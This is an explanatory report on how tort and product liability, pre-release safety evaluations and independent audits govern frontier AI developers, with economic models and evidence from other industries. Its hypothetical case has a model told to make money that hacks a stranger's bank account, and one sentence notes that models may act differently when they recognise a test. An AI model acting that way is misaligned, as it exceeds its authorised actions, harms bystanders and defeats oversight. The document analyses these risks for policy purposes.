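# How tort and product liability work alongside safety testing and independent audits of AI

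## What tort liability, safety evaluation and third-party assurance are

Tort liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to other people. The duty comes from the law itself, so it doesn't depend on a contract with them. It allows a person injured by an AI system to sue the company that built or operated it. Tort liability applies after harm has happened (*ex post*), while safety evaluation and third-party assurance take place beforehand (*ex ante*). In a safety evaluation, a developer or an outside group tests what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold, usually before release. In third-party assurance, an outside body examines a developer's system, tests or safety practices and reports what it has verified. The United States now applies all three, unevenly, to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

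*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a company releases a general-purpose model. Some months later, a user tells the model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the company intended. To add safety evaluation and third-party assurance to the case, suppose that the company had tested the model's hacking ability before release, and that an outside firm had reviewed the tests and found them sound. One account holder, who has never used the model, loses her savings.

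The company learned from its tests how the model performed on the tasks it had set, and could use the results to decide whether to release the model. The reviewer gave other people a reason to believe the company's account of those tests. Neither check puts money back in the account. Her bank may refund her, but then the bank bears the loss and, like her, it never dealt with the developer. Whoever is left with the loss can try to recover it from the user, the developer or perhaps the reviewer, mainly through tort law.

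### Why contract does not reach the bystander

A contract lets two parties decide in advance who will bear which risk. A business that buys access to a model can ask for a warranty, or accept a cap on damages in return for a lower price. The account holder had no opportunity to bargain. The developer's terms of use bind the user who accepted them, but they cannot take away a stranger's claims.

Tort law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not depend on a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it. In common-law countries, judges made most of this law case by case, and each American state has its own version. Civil-law countries such as France and Germany put the equivalent rules in their codes,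 and lawyers there call this non-contractual or extra-contractual liability. Because the duty is general, it covers a new technology even before legislatures pass laws specific to it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects tort to be the main body of law governing frontier AI as long as regulation that applies before harm occurs stays weak.

### Negligence

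Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person, called the claimant, must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish when a company's activity threatens people's bodies or property. Courts are much more reluctant to find a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, which is a problem for the account holder because she wasn't injured and none of her property was damaged. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that existing law would make the developer liable in their example. In his later article, Ramakrishnan urges courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, which suggests that the law doesn't already clearly cover her.

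Breach means that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a safeguard costs $2 million and would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $5 million and a reasonable company installs the safeguard. Courts rarely have such numbers. They look at precedent, at expert opinion and at what others in the industry do, and they generally treat a departure from the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance with regulations normally helps a defendant without settling the matter.

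Proving breach is hard for an outsider who doesn't know how the company trained or tested its model. In product liability law, the malfunction doctrine addresses similar difficulties by letting a claimant use the way a product failed as evidence that something was wrong with it. Ramakrishnan proposes a version of this doctrine for negligence. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime, such as emptying a stranger's bank account, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

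The claimant must prove both factual and legal causation. Factual causation means that the loss would not have occurred without the developer's carelessness. This can be hard to prove because the claimant may never find out that an AI system was involved, let alone which one, and several companies may stand between the developer and the harm, including firms that adapted the model for their own use. Legal causation requires that the harm was foreseeable. When a criminal deliberately misuses a product in a way the maker could not have foreseen, a court may treat the crime as an intervening cause that relieves the maker of liability. Frontier developers have publicly acknowledged that misuse is possible, which makes this defence harder for them to use. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and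 that states may split over AI in the same way.

Finally, the damage must be of a kind the law recognises. Election interference or a general decline in the quality of public information is hard to treat as injury to a person or damage to their property. A developer that takes reckless risks but happens to harm nobody is not liable in negligence.

### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took all due care. Careful testing would therefore not help a developer's defence, though it might still prevent the accident. The common law applies this rule to only a few activities, such as keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how great the danger is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much value it has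 for society. Developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts seldom add to the list, and they typically do not hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left its control.

Product liability is the more likely route to something stricter than negligence. It makes manufacturers and sellers answer for harm from defective products, and American law recognises three kinds of defect:

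- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a batch. Liability is strict. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a corrupted copy of a model, which is probably rare, since digital copies are normally identical.
- A design defect affects every unit. In many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The account holder might argue that the developer should have made the model ask for a person's approval before it touched any financial account.
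- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. A warning to the user about unsupervised money-making tasks might have prevented the theft, even though the victim would never have read it.

The alternative-design and warning tests depend on what was reasonable, so much of "strict" product liability resembles negligence in practice. Another threshold question is whether an AI model is a product at all. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was that it is not, unless it came inside a physical object. That has begun to change. In 2025, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for part of the claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first suits over a foundation model, and let the case proceed.

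### Evaluations, audits and certificates

An evaluation measures what a model does on a chosen set of tasks. A capability evaluation might test whether the model can break into a test network. A behavioural evaluation might test whether it resorts to hacking when told only to make money. A safeguard evaluation might test whether a determined user can get past its refusals and filters. The developer in the example tested the model's capability, but its behaviour harmed the account holder, so even a sound review of that test would not have caught the problem.

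Even the right test can miss rare failures. Suppose the developer had given the model 1,000 money-making tasks and seen no thefts. If the true rate of theft is p per task, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result is compatible with up to about three thefts per thousand tasks, or 3,000 in a million. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of what users will ask for. In practice, users bring tools, accounts and instructions that testers did not anticipate, developers update models after release, and a model may behave differently when it can recognise a test. Applying the results to conditions that were not tested therefore requires judgement.

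An audit examines the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* of 2026 deals with both evaluations and audits. It requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, the safeguards they then apply and their use of outside evaluators to assess the risks. It also requires an annual audit, in which an independent third party reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, subject to security rules, whereas outside evaluators usually have to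 negotiate their access.

These provisions don't require the auditor to run any tests on a model. Because the developer writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a lax framework. But an audit can reveal that a company skipped tests it had promised or ignored their results, which no test score would show.

A certificate reduces such a finding to a record that a system or organisation met a particular standard on a certain date. Its usefulness depends on what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a company can be certified under it even if nobody has checked whether a particular model steals.

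### Who requires outside checks in the United States

By early December 2026, three states had passed laws on frontier models, and six companies had accepted dated commitments to the White House. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) compares the state laws, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

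| Measure | Outside check | Binding | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in risk assessments; no audit | Yes | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | The same disclosure; no audit | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (July 2026) | The same disclosure, and an annual independent audit | Yes | Act in force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later |
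| White House accord (September 2026) | Each company hires an external auditor | No | Hiring by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |

According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of SB 53, a large developer's report on a new model must cover its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside involvement. A developer that involved no outsiders could apparently comply by saying so.

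California and New York both considered requiring annual third-party audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's original act also required an annual audit, but the legislature dropped it when it rewrote the law on California's model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois is therefore the only one of the three states to mandate audits, and no developer has to undergo one there until 2028. In September 2026, California created a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, along with a framework for independent verification organisations under SB 813, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

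The White House accord has earlier deadlines but no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. The September text set no deadlines, and the companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They are also to form internal teams to monitor model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is close to what went wrong in the bank-account example.

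Some companies have agreed to government testing too. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI committed to letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a broader voluntary framework for government review followed in August, and that the administration kept its rules private. The EU's AI Act imposes its own testing duties.

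The state laws would do little for the account holder. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Illinois lists theft by a model without meaningful human oversight as relevant conduct, but the loss from one emptied account is far below the required scale. The Illinois Act gives private people no right to sue over a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's emergency management agency can itself charge developers $1,000 a day for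 a missing or false disclosure statement. Civil penalties go into a state fund.

The engrossed bill (the text as amended on its way through the legislature) preserved all rights and remedies under other law, so the account holder can still sue in tort. If the developer also broke the Illinois Act, she could offer that as evidence of carelessness, though a court might say the legislature wrote the Act to prevent catastrophes, not the theft of one person's savings.

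## When to use liability, prior checks or both

Better testing might have prevented the theft of the account holder's savings, and a lawsuit might recover them. Both cost money, so lawmakers have to decide how much to rely on each. Economists studied that choice long before frontier AI existed, with drugs, dams and toxic waste in mind. They usually call the alternative to liability "regulation", meaning a rule that a company must satisfy whether or not it has hurt anyone. A compulsory safety evaluation counts as regulation if the company must reach some level of safety to pass. A duty only to run a test and publish the result is weaker, because the company still chooses how safe to be.

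### Shavell's four determinants

Much of the later work starts from a framework by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a journal in 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer.

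Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company understands its risks better than officials do. A frontier developer usually does, because it has the training records, internal test results and data on how people use the model. But this is mainly an advantage of strict liability. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) points out that a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm that occurred, whereas a court applying negligence has to work out which precautions were worth taking, just as a regulator would. Most plaintiffs suing AI developers will probably have to prove negligence or something close to it. The developer also does not always know more. A government may have secret intelligence about people trying to build a weapon, and an evaluator that has tested several companies' models may notice a pattern that no single company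 can see.

The choice depends partly on whether the developer could pay for the harm. Any frontier developer could cover a loss like the account holder's, which favours liability. Damages from a catastrophe could exceed a developer's assets, and that is a reason to use prior checks.

The chance of a lawsuit also depends on the type of harm. Shavell's examples of harms that escape suit are cancers with several possible causes, injuries that appear only after many years, and losses spread so thinly that no single victim would find a case worthwhile. Victims who can't trace their loss to a particular AI model are in a similar position. Someone harmed in a conversation with a chatbot is better placed to sue, because there is a transcript and the company's name is on the app.

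Administrative cost generally favours liability, because courts act only after harm occurs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrates this with restaurant sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, so it saves $3,000 in expected harm. If checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, an inspector who visits every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, which happens to 1 per cent of restaurants with sprinklers, so its average cost is $5 per restaurant. In his model, random inspections narrow this gap but do not close it. Because courts examine so few cases, they can also examine each one in more detail than an inspector could.

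This argument is weaker for frontier developers than for restaurants. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so checking every one is affordable, and the harm they could cause is very large. The many firms that build products on top of frontier models resemble restaurants more closely.

Shavell thought the law of his day roughly followed his four points, with liability handling everyday accidents and regulation taking a large role in health and environmental risks. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the developer may know the most about how its model could cause a disaster but expect to pay for only part of the damage.

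### The formal model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the first three determinants into mathematical form and left out administrative cost. The model has five ingredients:

- x is the amount that a company spends on care.
- p(x) is the probability of an accident. It falls as x rises, but each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction.
- h is the harm an accident would cause. It differs between companies. Each company knows its own h, while the regulator knows only how h is distributed across the industry.
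- q is the chance that a company which causes harm is sued.
- y is the value of a company's assets, the most it can pay.

Society wants the sum of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h, to be as small as possible. The ideal level of care, x\*(h), is the point where

1 = −p′(x)h

so that the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. More dangerous companies should spend more.

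Under strict liability alone, a company minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where x is its spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident, q is the probability of being sued if one happens, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. It acts as if an accident would cause harm of only q · min(h, y), so it spends too little unless it is certain to be sued and its assets cover the whole harm. A company that could cause more harm still spends more, at least until the harm exceeds its assets.

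Under regulation alone, the regulator has to set one standard for all companies because it can't tell which ones pose more risk. Its best option is to require the level of care ideal for a company of average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

When both apply, each company spends on safety either the amount the standard requires or the amount that the threat of damages makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. Shavell proved that the best policy depends on q and y. If both are high enough that every company would pay in full, liability alone is ideal. If either is very low, liability adds nothing to the standard. In between, using both liability and a standard is better than using either alone, and the best standard is lower than it would be without liability.

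Adding liability lowers the best standard because it changes which companies the standard affects. Without liability, lowering the standard makes every company less careful. With liability, the more dangerous companies already take more care than the standard requires, to avoid paying damages, so lowering it affects only the safer companies, from which the regulator was demanding too much. The best standard is therefore the ideal level of care for the average company among those it still binds.

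In Shavell's numerical example, harms range from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard without liability requires companies to spend $86.12 on care. Adding liability lowers the best standard to $70 if companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, and to $76 if they have $70,000 in assets and a 65 per cent chance. If they have $60,000 in assets and a 50 per cent chance, the best standard is still $86.12, so liability is redundant.

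He also considered a regulator that knows the size of an extra harm common to all the companies, while the companies only expect it to be $10,000 on average. In the case with $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of suit, the best standard is $81 if the regulator knows that the extra harm is $20,000. If it knows that the extra harm is $0, the best standard is zero, because the companies are already more careful than they need to be. So if a government has secret evidence that AI models are more dangerous than developers believe, it has a reason to set a stricter standard, even if developers know their own systems better.

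### A worked example with two developers

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of AI developer. Amounts of money are in millions of dollars. An accident would cause harm of 100 at the lower-risk developer and 400 at the higher-risk one. A developer of either kind that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), which is 10 per cent if it spends nothing and 2 per cent if it spends 4. Victims sue half the time (q = 0.5). Both kinds of developer are strictly liable and can pay in full.

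The condition for ideal care becomes 1 = 0.1h/(1 + x)², so x = √(0.1h) − 1, which is 2.16 for the lower-risk developer and 5.32 for the higher-risk one. Halving h in this formula gives the level of care under liability alone, since each developer expects to pay only half the time.

| Rule | Care, lower-risk developer | Care, higher-risk developer | Social cost, lower-risk | Social cost, higher-risk | Mean social cost |
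|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 40.00 | 25.00 |
| Liability alone | 1.24 | 3.47 | 5.71 | 12.42 | 9.06 |
| One standard of 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 12.00 | 9.00 |
| Floor of 2.16 plus liability | 2.16 | 3.47 | 5.32 | 12.42 | 8.87 |
| Ideal | 2.16 | 5.32 | 5.32 | 11.65 | 8.49 |

The best single standard is 4, but it makes the lower-risk developer spend almost twice what its risk justifies and lets the higher-risk developer spend too little. Lowering the standard to 2.16 is exactly right for the lower-risk developer and saves 0.68. The higher-risk developer cuts its spending only to 3.47, because it still faces damages of 400 half the time, and this cut costs society 0.42. Because the saving is larger than the loss, combining the lower standard with liability is better than using the best standard alone. That would not be true if meeting the standard excused a developer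 from liability, since the higher-risk developer would then also cut its spending to 2.16.

The advantage is small and depends on the numbers used. If victims sued less than about 45 per cent of the time, the higher-risk developer would reduce its care too much when the standard was lowered, and a standard of 4 that does not rely on liability would again be best.

### Substitutes and complements

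Two tools are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if having one makes the other more valuable. Writers on liability and regulation often use "complements" more loosely, to mean that using both is better than using either alone. In the two-developer example, using both is best, but the tools are close substitutes in the strict sense because either alone achieves nearly all the savings. Compared with having no law, the standard alone saves 16.00 and liability alone saves 15.94. Adding a floor to liability saves only a further 0.19, and adding liability to the standard saves a further 0.13.

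The same is true of a test that measures how dangerous a developer is. If a perfect evaluation revealed each developer's h, the regulator could set separate standards of 2.16 and 5.32 and reach the ideal. The evaluation would be worth 0.51 per developer to a regulator relying on a single standard, and 0.38 if liability were already in place.

Some checks are complements of liability in the strict sense that each makes the other more effective. An audit might require no particular level of care but leave a record that victims can use, raising the chance of a lawsuit from 50 to 80 per cent. In this model, the audit would achieve nothing without liability but would cut the mean social cost from 9.06 to 8.55 with it, a bigger improvement than the floor provides. Whether prior checks and liability reinforce each other therefore depends on whether the check forces a level of safety or produces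 evidence.

### When nobody knows what the courts will require

The figures above assume strict liability. If courts applied a negligence rule without mistakes, no floor would be needed. The higher-risk developer would owe nothing if it spent the ideal 5.32 on care. If it spent less, its care and expected damages would total at least 7.94, even though victims sue only half the time. Both developers would therefore choose their ideal levels of care. In this example, an accurate negligence rule works as long as victims sue at least a quarter of the time.

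Courts are unlikely to be that accurate about a new technology, and developers can't be sure in advance where a court will draw the line. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) studies how this uncertainty affects precautions. It sets aside bankruptcy and the chance of escaping suit, so its argument for using both tools is separate from Shavell's.

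In the working-paper version, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), a firm knows how much care is ideal but not how much a court will demand. Let C(x) be the cost of care and A(x) the expected accident losses. R(x) is the chance that the court will demand more than x, and g(x) is the probability density of the court's standard at x, that is, how likely the court is to draw the line right there. The firm minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x). When it is already taking ideal care, a little more care changes its expected costs by

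C′(x\*)[1 − R(x\*)] − A(x\*)g(x\*)

per unit. The first term reflects the chance that the court would have been satisfied with less. In that case the firm owes nothing either way and gets no return on the extra care. The second reflects the chance that the extra care tips the verdict and spares the firm the entire bill. If the first term is larger, the firm takes less than ideal care. If the second is larger, it takes more.

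Firms take too little care when the legal standard is very uncertain, because spending a little more is unlikely to change the verdict. They take too much when they know roughly but not exactly what the standard requires, because a small safety margin then protects them from a large loss. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of high uncertainty and car accidents as an example of low uncertainty. Frontier AI now looks more like genetic engineering, as courts have decided few cases about what a reasonable developer does. Firms' expectations may also be biased. They take too little care if they expect courts to be much more lenient than they should be, and too much if they expect, for instance, that juries will sympathise with the victims of a shocking accident.

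A minimum safety rule always increases care in this model, even at firms that were already above the minimum. Under the model's assumptions, no court will accept less care than the rule requires, so a firm that learns of the rule concludes that courts will probably require more than it had thought. The extra care helps if firms were taking too little and does harm if they were already taking too much. As in Shavell's model, the best minimum is below the ideal level of care, because liability leads firms to take more care than the minimum requires.

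Two later papers found weaknesses in this argument. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, noticed that the proofs treat the damages a firm expects to pay when found liable as equal to average damages, but the two can differ if courts are stricter after worse accidents. The results still hold if courts award the average harm and the chance of an accident doesn't depend on how the court later sees the case. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, made the more basic objection that a regulator in the model of Kolstad and colleagues could simply require the ideal level of care, so the model can't explain why anyone would want liability as well. The result of Kolstad and colleagues is best read as advice for a legal system that already has negligence law, such as the American one. In such a system, the argument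 for minimum AI safety rules is strongest while there is little case law, and weakens as courts make their expectations clearer.

### Regulation as early information

When courts are unpredictable, a company may take too little care, or it may decide not to release a useful product at all. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009), later published as *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013), treats regulation as a way to tell companies early what courts will expect of them.

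In their model, unsafe firms need extra precautions and safe firms don't. After an accident, a court can see whether the firm took precautions but sometimes misjudges whether it needed them. Suppose, again in millions of dollars, that safeguards for an AI model cost 10, that an unsafe model without them has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and that courts correctly recognise an unsafe model 80 per cent of the time. Damages must then be at least 10/(0.1 × 0.8) = 125 to make the developer install the safeguards. Suppose also that a safe model has a 5 per cent chance of an accident with or without safeguards, and that courts wrongly call it unsafe 20 per cent of the time. Its developer then faces expected damages of 0.05 × 0.2 × 125 = 1.25, despite having done nothing wrong. A developer that expects to earn less than this won't release the model, even if the public would gain much more from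 it.

A regulator can help by classifying models as safe or unsafe before release, if courts reduce damages for the models it clears. This helps partly because it adds a second opinion and partly because it comes before the developer decides whether to release the model, when the developer can still act on it. The drawback of classifying models this early is that if the regulator clears an unsafe one by mistake, it will probably go without safeguards, because its developer no longer has enough reason to pay for them.

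How much to reduce damages for firms that pass a prior check depends on whether an unsafe product would be worth having even without precautions. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that if its benefits would exceed its expected harm, as with some medicines, these firms should owe nothing. Otherwise, as with aeroplanes, they should owe reduced damages. An AI model that could help to cause mass deaths would seem to belong with aeroplanes.

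The theory holds only if courts sometimes mistake safe firms for unsafe ones and the public gains more from the product than the firm does. If either condition fails, negligence law alone works just as well. It is hard to say whether the public gains more from a new frontier model than its developer does. Inventors rarely capture the full value of what they invent, but some of a new model's revenue may come from customers who were already using a rival's nearly identical model.

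The regulator in this theory also decides whether a particular product needs more precautions, which most current checks of AI do not do. An Illinois auditor, for example, will report whether a developer has followed its own framework, but the developer will learn little from that report about what a court would consider reasonable.

Economists have since modelled AI directly. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. Compulsory testing combined with developer liability came close to the best possible outcome when testing was cheap, even if developers could not pay for all the harm. In the 2026 version, they propose a two-stage policy, which achieves the best outcome in their model. The regulator first decides between immediate release and a controlled trial, then uses any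 trial results to allow or withdraw the algorithm. The 2023 result is more relevant where the law already has liability but there is no licensing authority. Its dependence on cheap testing is a serious limitation, because an inexpensive test is of little use if it misses the dangerous behaviour.

### When joint use fails

Running two systems costs more than running one. In the two-developer example, the mix saves about $190,000 per developer compared with liability alone, so checking that each developer meets the minimum standard is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Lawsuits are rarer than checks, because under the mix a developer has on average a 1.35 per cent chance of causing an accident and being sued. Liability is therefore worth keeping alongside the standard as long as a case costs less than about $9.6 million to litigate. Both limits would rise in proportion if all the sums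 in the example were larger, as they could well be for frontier AI.

Lawmakers could also lose the benefit by setting the floor as if liability did not exist. With a floor of 4, the higher-risk developer would do no more than required, because damages alone would take it only to 3.47. The mean social cost would be 9.00, the same as under regulation alone, and the public would also pay for the courts.

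Schmitz raises a different doubt about joint use. It helps in Shavell's model partly because many victims never sue, which leaves total damages too low. If victims sue half the time, courts could double the damages. In the example, both developers would then take ideal care if they could pay 200 and 800. If each had only 400, the lower-risk developer would spend 2.16 and the higher-risk one 3.47, exactly as they would under the floor and liability together, so the floor would add nothing. Schmitz proves that joint use never helps when damages are adjusted in this way and all injurers have the same wealth. It can help when wealth varies, because the standard then controls the poorer firms while liability controls the richer ones. This seems to fit the AI industry, which has both start-ups and giants. Courts also normally compensate only the victim who sues, without raising the award to account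 for those who don't.

Damages can also fall short because awards for a death tend to reflect lost earnings, as Shavell notes, so they are low for children and old people. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that such incomplete compensation can itself justify using both liability and safety regulation when potential victims can affect their exposure to the risk.

The opposite danger is over-deterrence. If developers already take more care than is worthwhile because they fear an unpredictable jury, the model of Kolstad and colleagues implies that a new safety rule will make them even more overcautious. They may spend money on precautions that prevent little harm, or delay models that would have done more good than damage. Lawmakers can't easily tell whether developers are taking too much care or too little. For small, familiar harms that victims can trace, over-deterrence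 is a real risk, and adding a prior check may well be a mistake. For catastrophic harms, developers would probably pay for only part of the damage, so too little care seems much more likely.

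## What other industries show about liability and safety

In the models above, companies take more care when they expect to pay for the harm they cause. Courts have decided too few AI cases to show whether real companies do the same. Medicine, small aircraft, medical devices and vaccines offer better evidence, because legislatures and courts have changed liability in those fields for some defendants and not for others. The results are mixed, and they depend a good deal on who could have prevented the harm and how strictly a regulator was already checking the product.

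### Malpractice law and patient harm

American states have reformed their medical malpractice laws at different times, so researchers can compare a state that has just changed its law with states that haven't. A common reform is a cap on non-economic damages, the part of an award that covers pain and suffering. If fear of being sued makes doctors more careful, a cap should make patients less safe. If it mainly makes them order unnecessary procedures to protect themselves, a cap should do little harm and might save money.

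Two studies of childbirth reached different conclusions about whether malpractice liability affects safety. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) used US birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that caps on damages increased both complications of labour and caesarean sections. The study also examined the "deep pockets" rule, which lets a claimant collect the whole award from any one of several defendants at fault, often the hospital. When states restricted that rule, complications and caesareans fell, probably because doctors then had to answer for more of their own mistakes. *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?* (Yang, Studdert and Subramanian, 2012) also followed births over time, but found no link between the odds of a bad outcome and either tort reforms or the price of malpractice insurance. Yang and colleagues suggested that obstetricians might already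 be taking more precautions than were worthwhile. Insurance prices are a rough measure of pressure on doctors, though, since a careless doctor often pays much the same as a careful one.

Research on hospitals is also divided over whether caps on malpractice damages make care less safe. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with control states. They used official patient safety indicators, which count events that good care should usually prevent, and found that preventable harm rose after the caps. Five states is a small sample, and the indicators depend on how accurately hospitals record what went wrong. Frakes and Jena used similar indicators and more than 25 years of hospital discharge records, and found no sign that caps made care worse. They did find that care improved when states began to hold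 doctors to a higher clinical standard, but they detected no harm when states lowered the standard.

All four studies share a weakness. States choose when to reform, often when insurance prices are rising, and whatever is driving up prices may also affect patients. None of the reforms abolished liability, either. A doctor in a state with a cap must still pay for a patient's medical bills and lost earnings, so a small effect from a cap doesn't mean that liability as a whole has a small effect. In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a reviewer of Zabinski and Black's work called the evidence on deterrence "maddeningly inconclusive" after four decades of research. The most useful clue may be Frakes and Jena's finding that what the law required of doctors mattered more than how much they might have to pay.

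### Old aircraft and careful owners

Liability can also change how much care victims take. Shavell explains that people who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves, a problem economists call moral hazard. Courts can reduce it by refusing damages to careless victims, but they can rarely judge whether someone engaged in a risky activity too often.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 made it possible to measure how manufacturers' liability affects the care that owners and pilots take. It ended manufacturers' product liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were more than 18 years old. Manufacturers had settled the designs long before then, so any sudden change in accidents at that age would have to come from owners and pilots. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982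 to 2003 and compared those on either side of the 18-year line, before and after the Act, adjusting for model and age. Losing the right to sue reduced the chance of an accident by about 11 per cent, from roughly 0.74 to 0.66 per cent a year. According to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), the fall was 13.6 per cent in the published version.

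Owners appear to have changed their habits, flying about two-thirds fewer hours at night and retiring old aircraft sooner. Helland and Tabarrok had no general record of other precautions, so they looked at aircraft in accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, on the theory that bad weather affects careful and careless pilots equally. After the Act, more of the older aircraft in this group had passed a recent inspection, and more of their crews were wearing seat belts.

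The fall in accidents is less impressive when broken down by severity. Only minor accidents fell, and they made up 12 per cent of the total, so they would have had to disappear almost completely to produce the overall result. Helland and Tabarrok themselves thought a fall that large was implausible. Their estimate that the Act would save 58 lives a year assumes that fatal accidents fell in the same proportion as the rest, which conflicts with the finding that serious accidents did not fall.

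The study also didn't test whether liability makes manufacturers design safer aircraft, because it held the design constant. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) looked at the manufacturers and found that liability could make flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and sales of new small aircraft fell by 90 per cent. Pilots kept flying older aircraft, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Their weakest step is blaming liability for the whole collapse in sales, since those years also included a deep recession.

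### Lawsuits and new products

Small aircraft are an extreme case. Most of the evidence on innovation comes from medical devices, and it suggests that the effect of liability depends on who has to pay.

In the early 1990s, after the manufacturer of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, since the profits were tiny compared with the possible damages. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared implants with technologies unaffected by the litigation and found a large fall in innovation among implant makers. The suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly. This was one unusual episode, but it shows how a lawsuit against a supplier can damage the industry it supplies.

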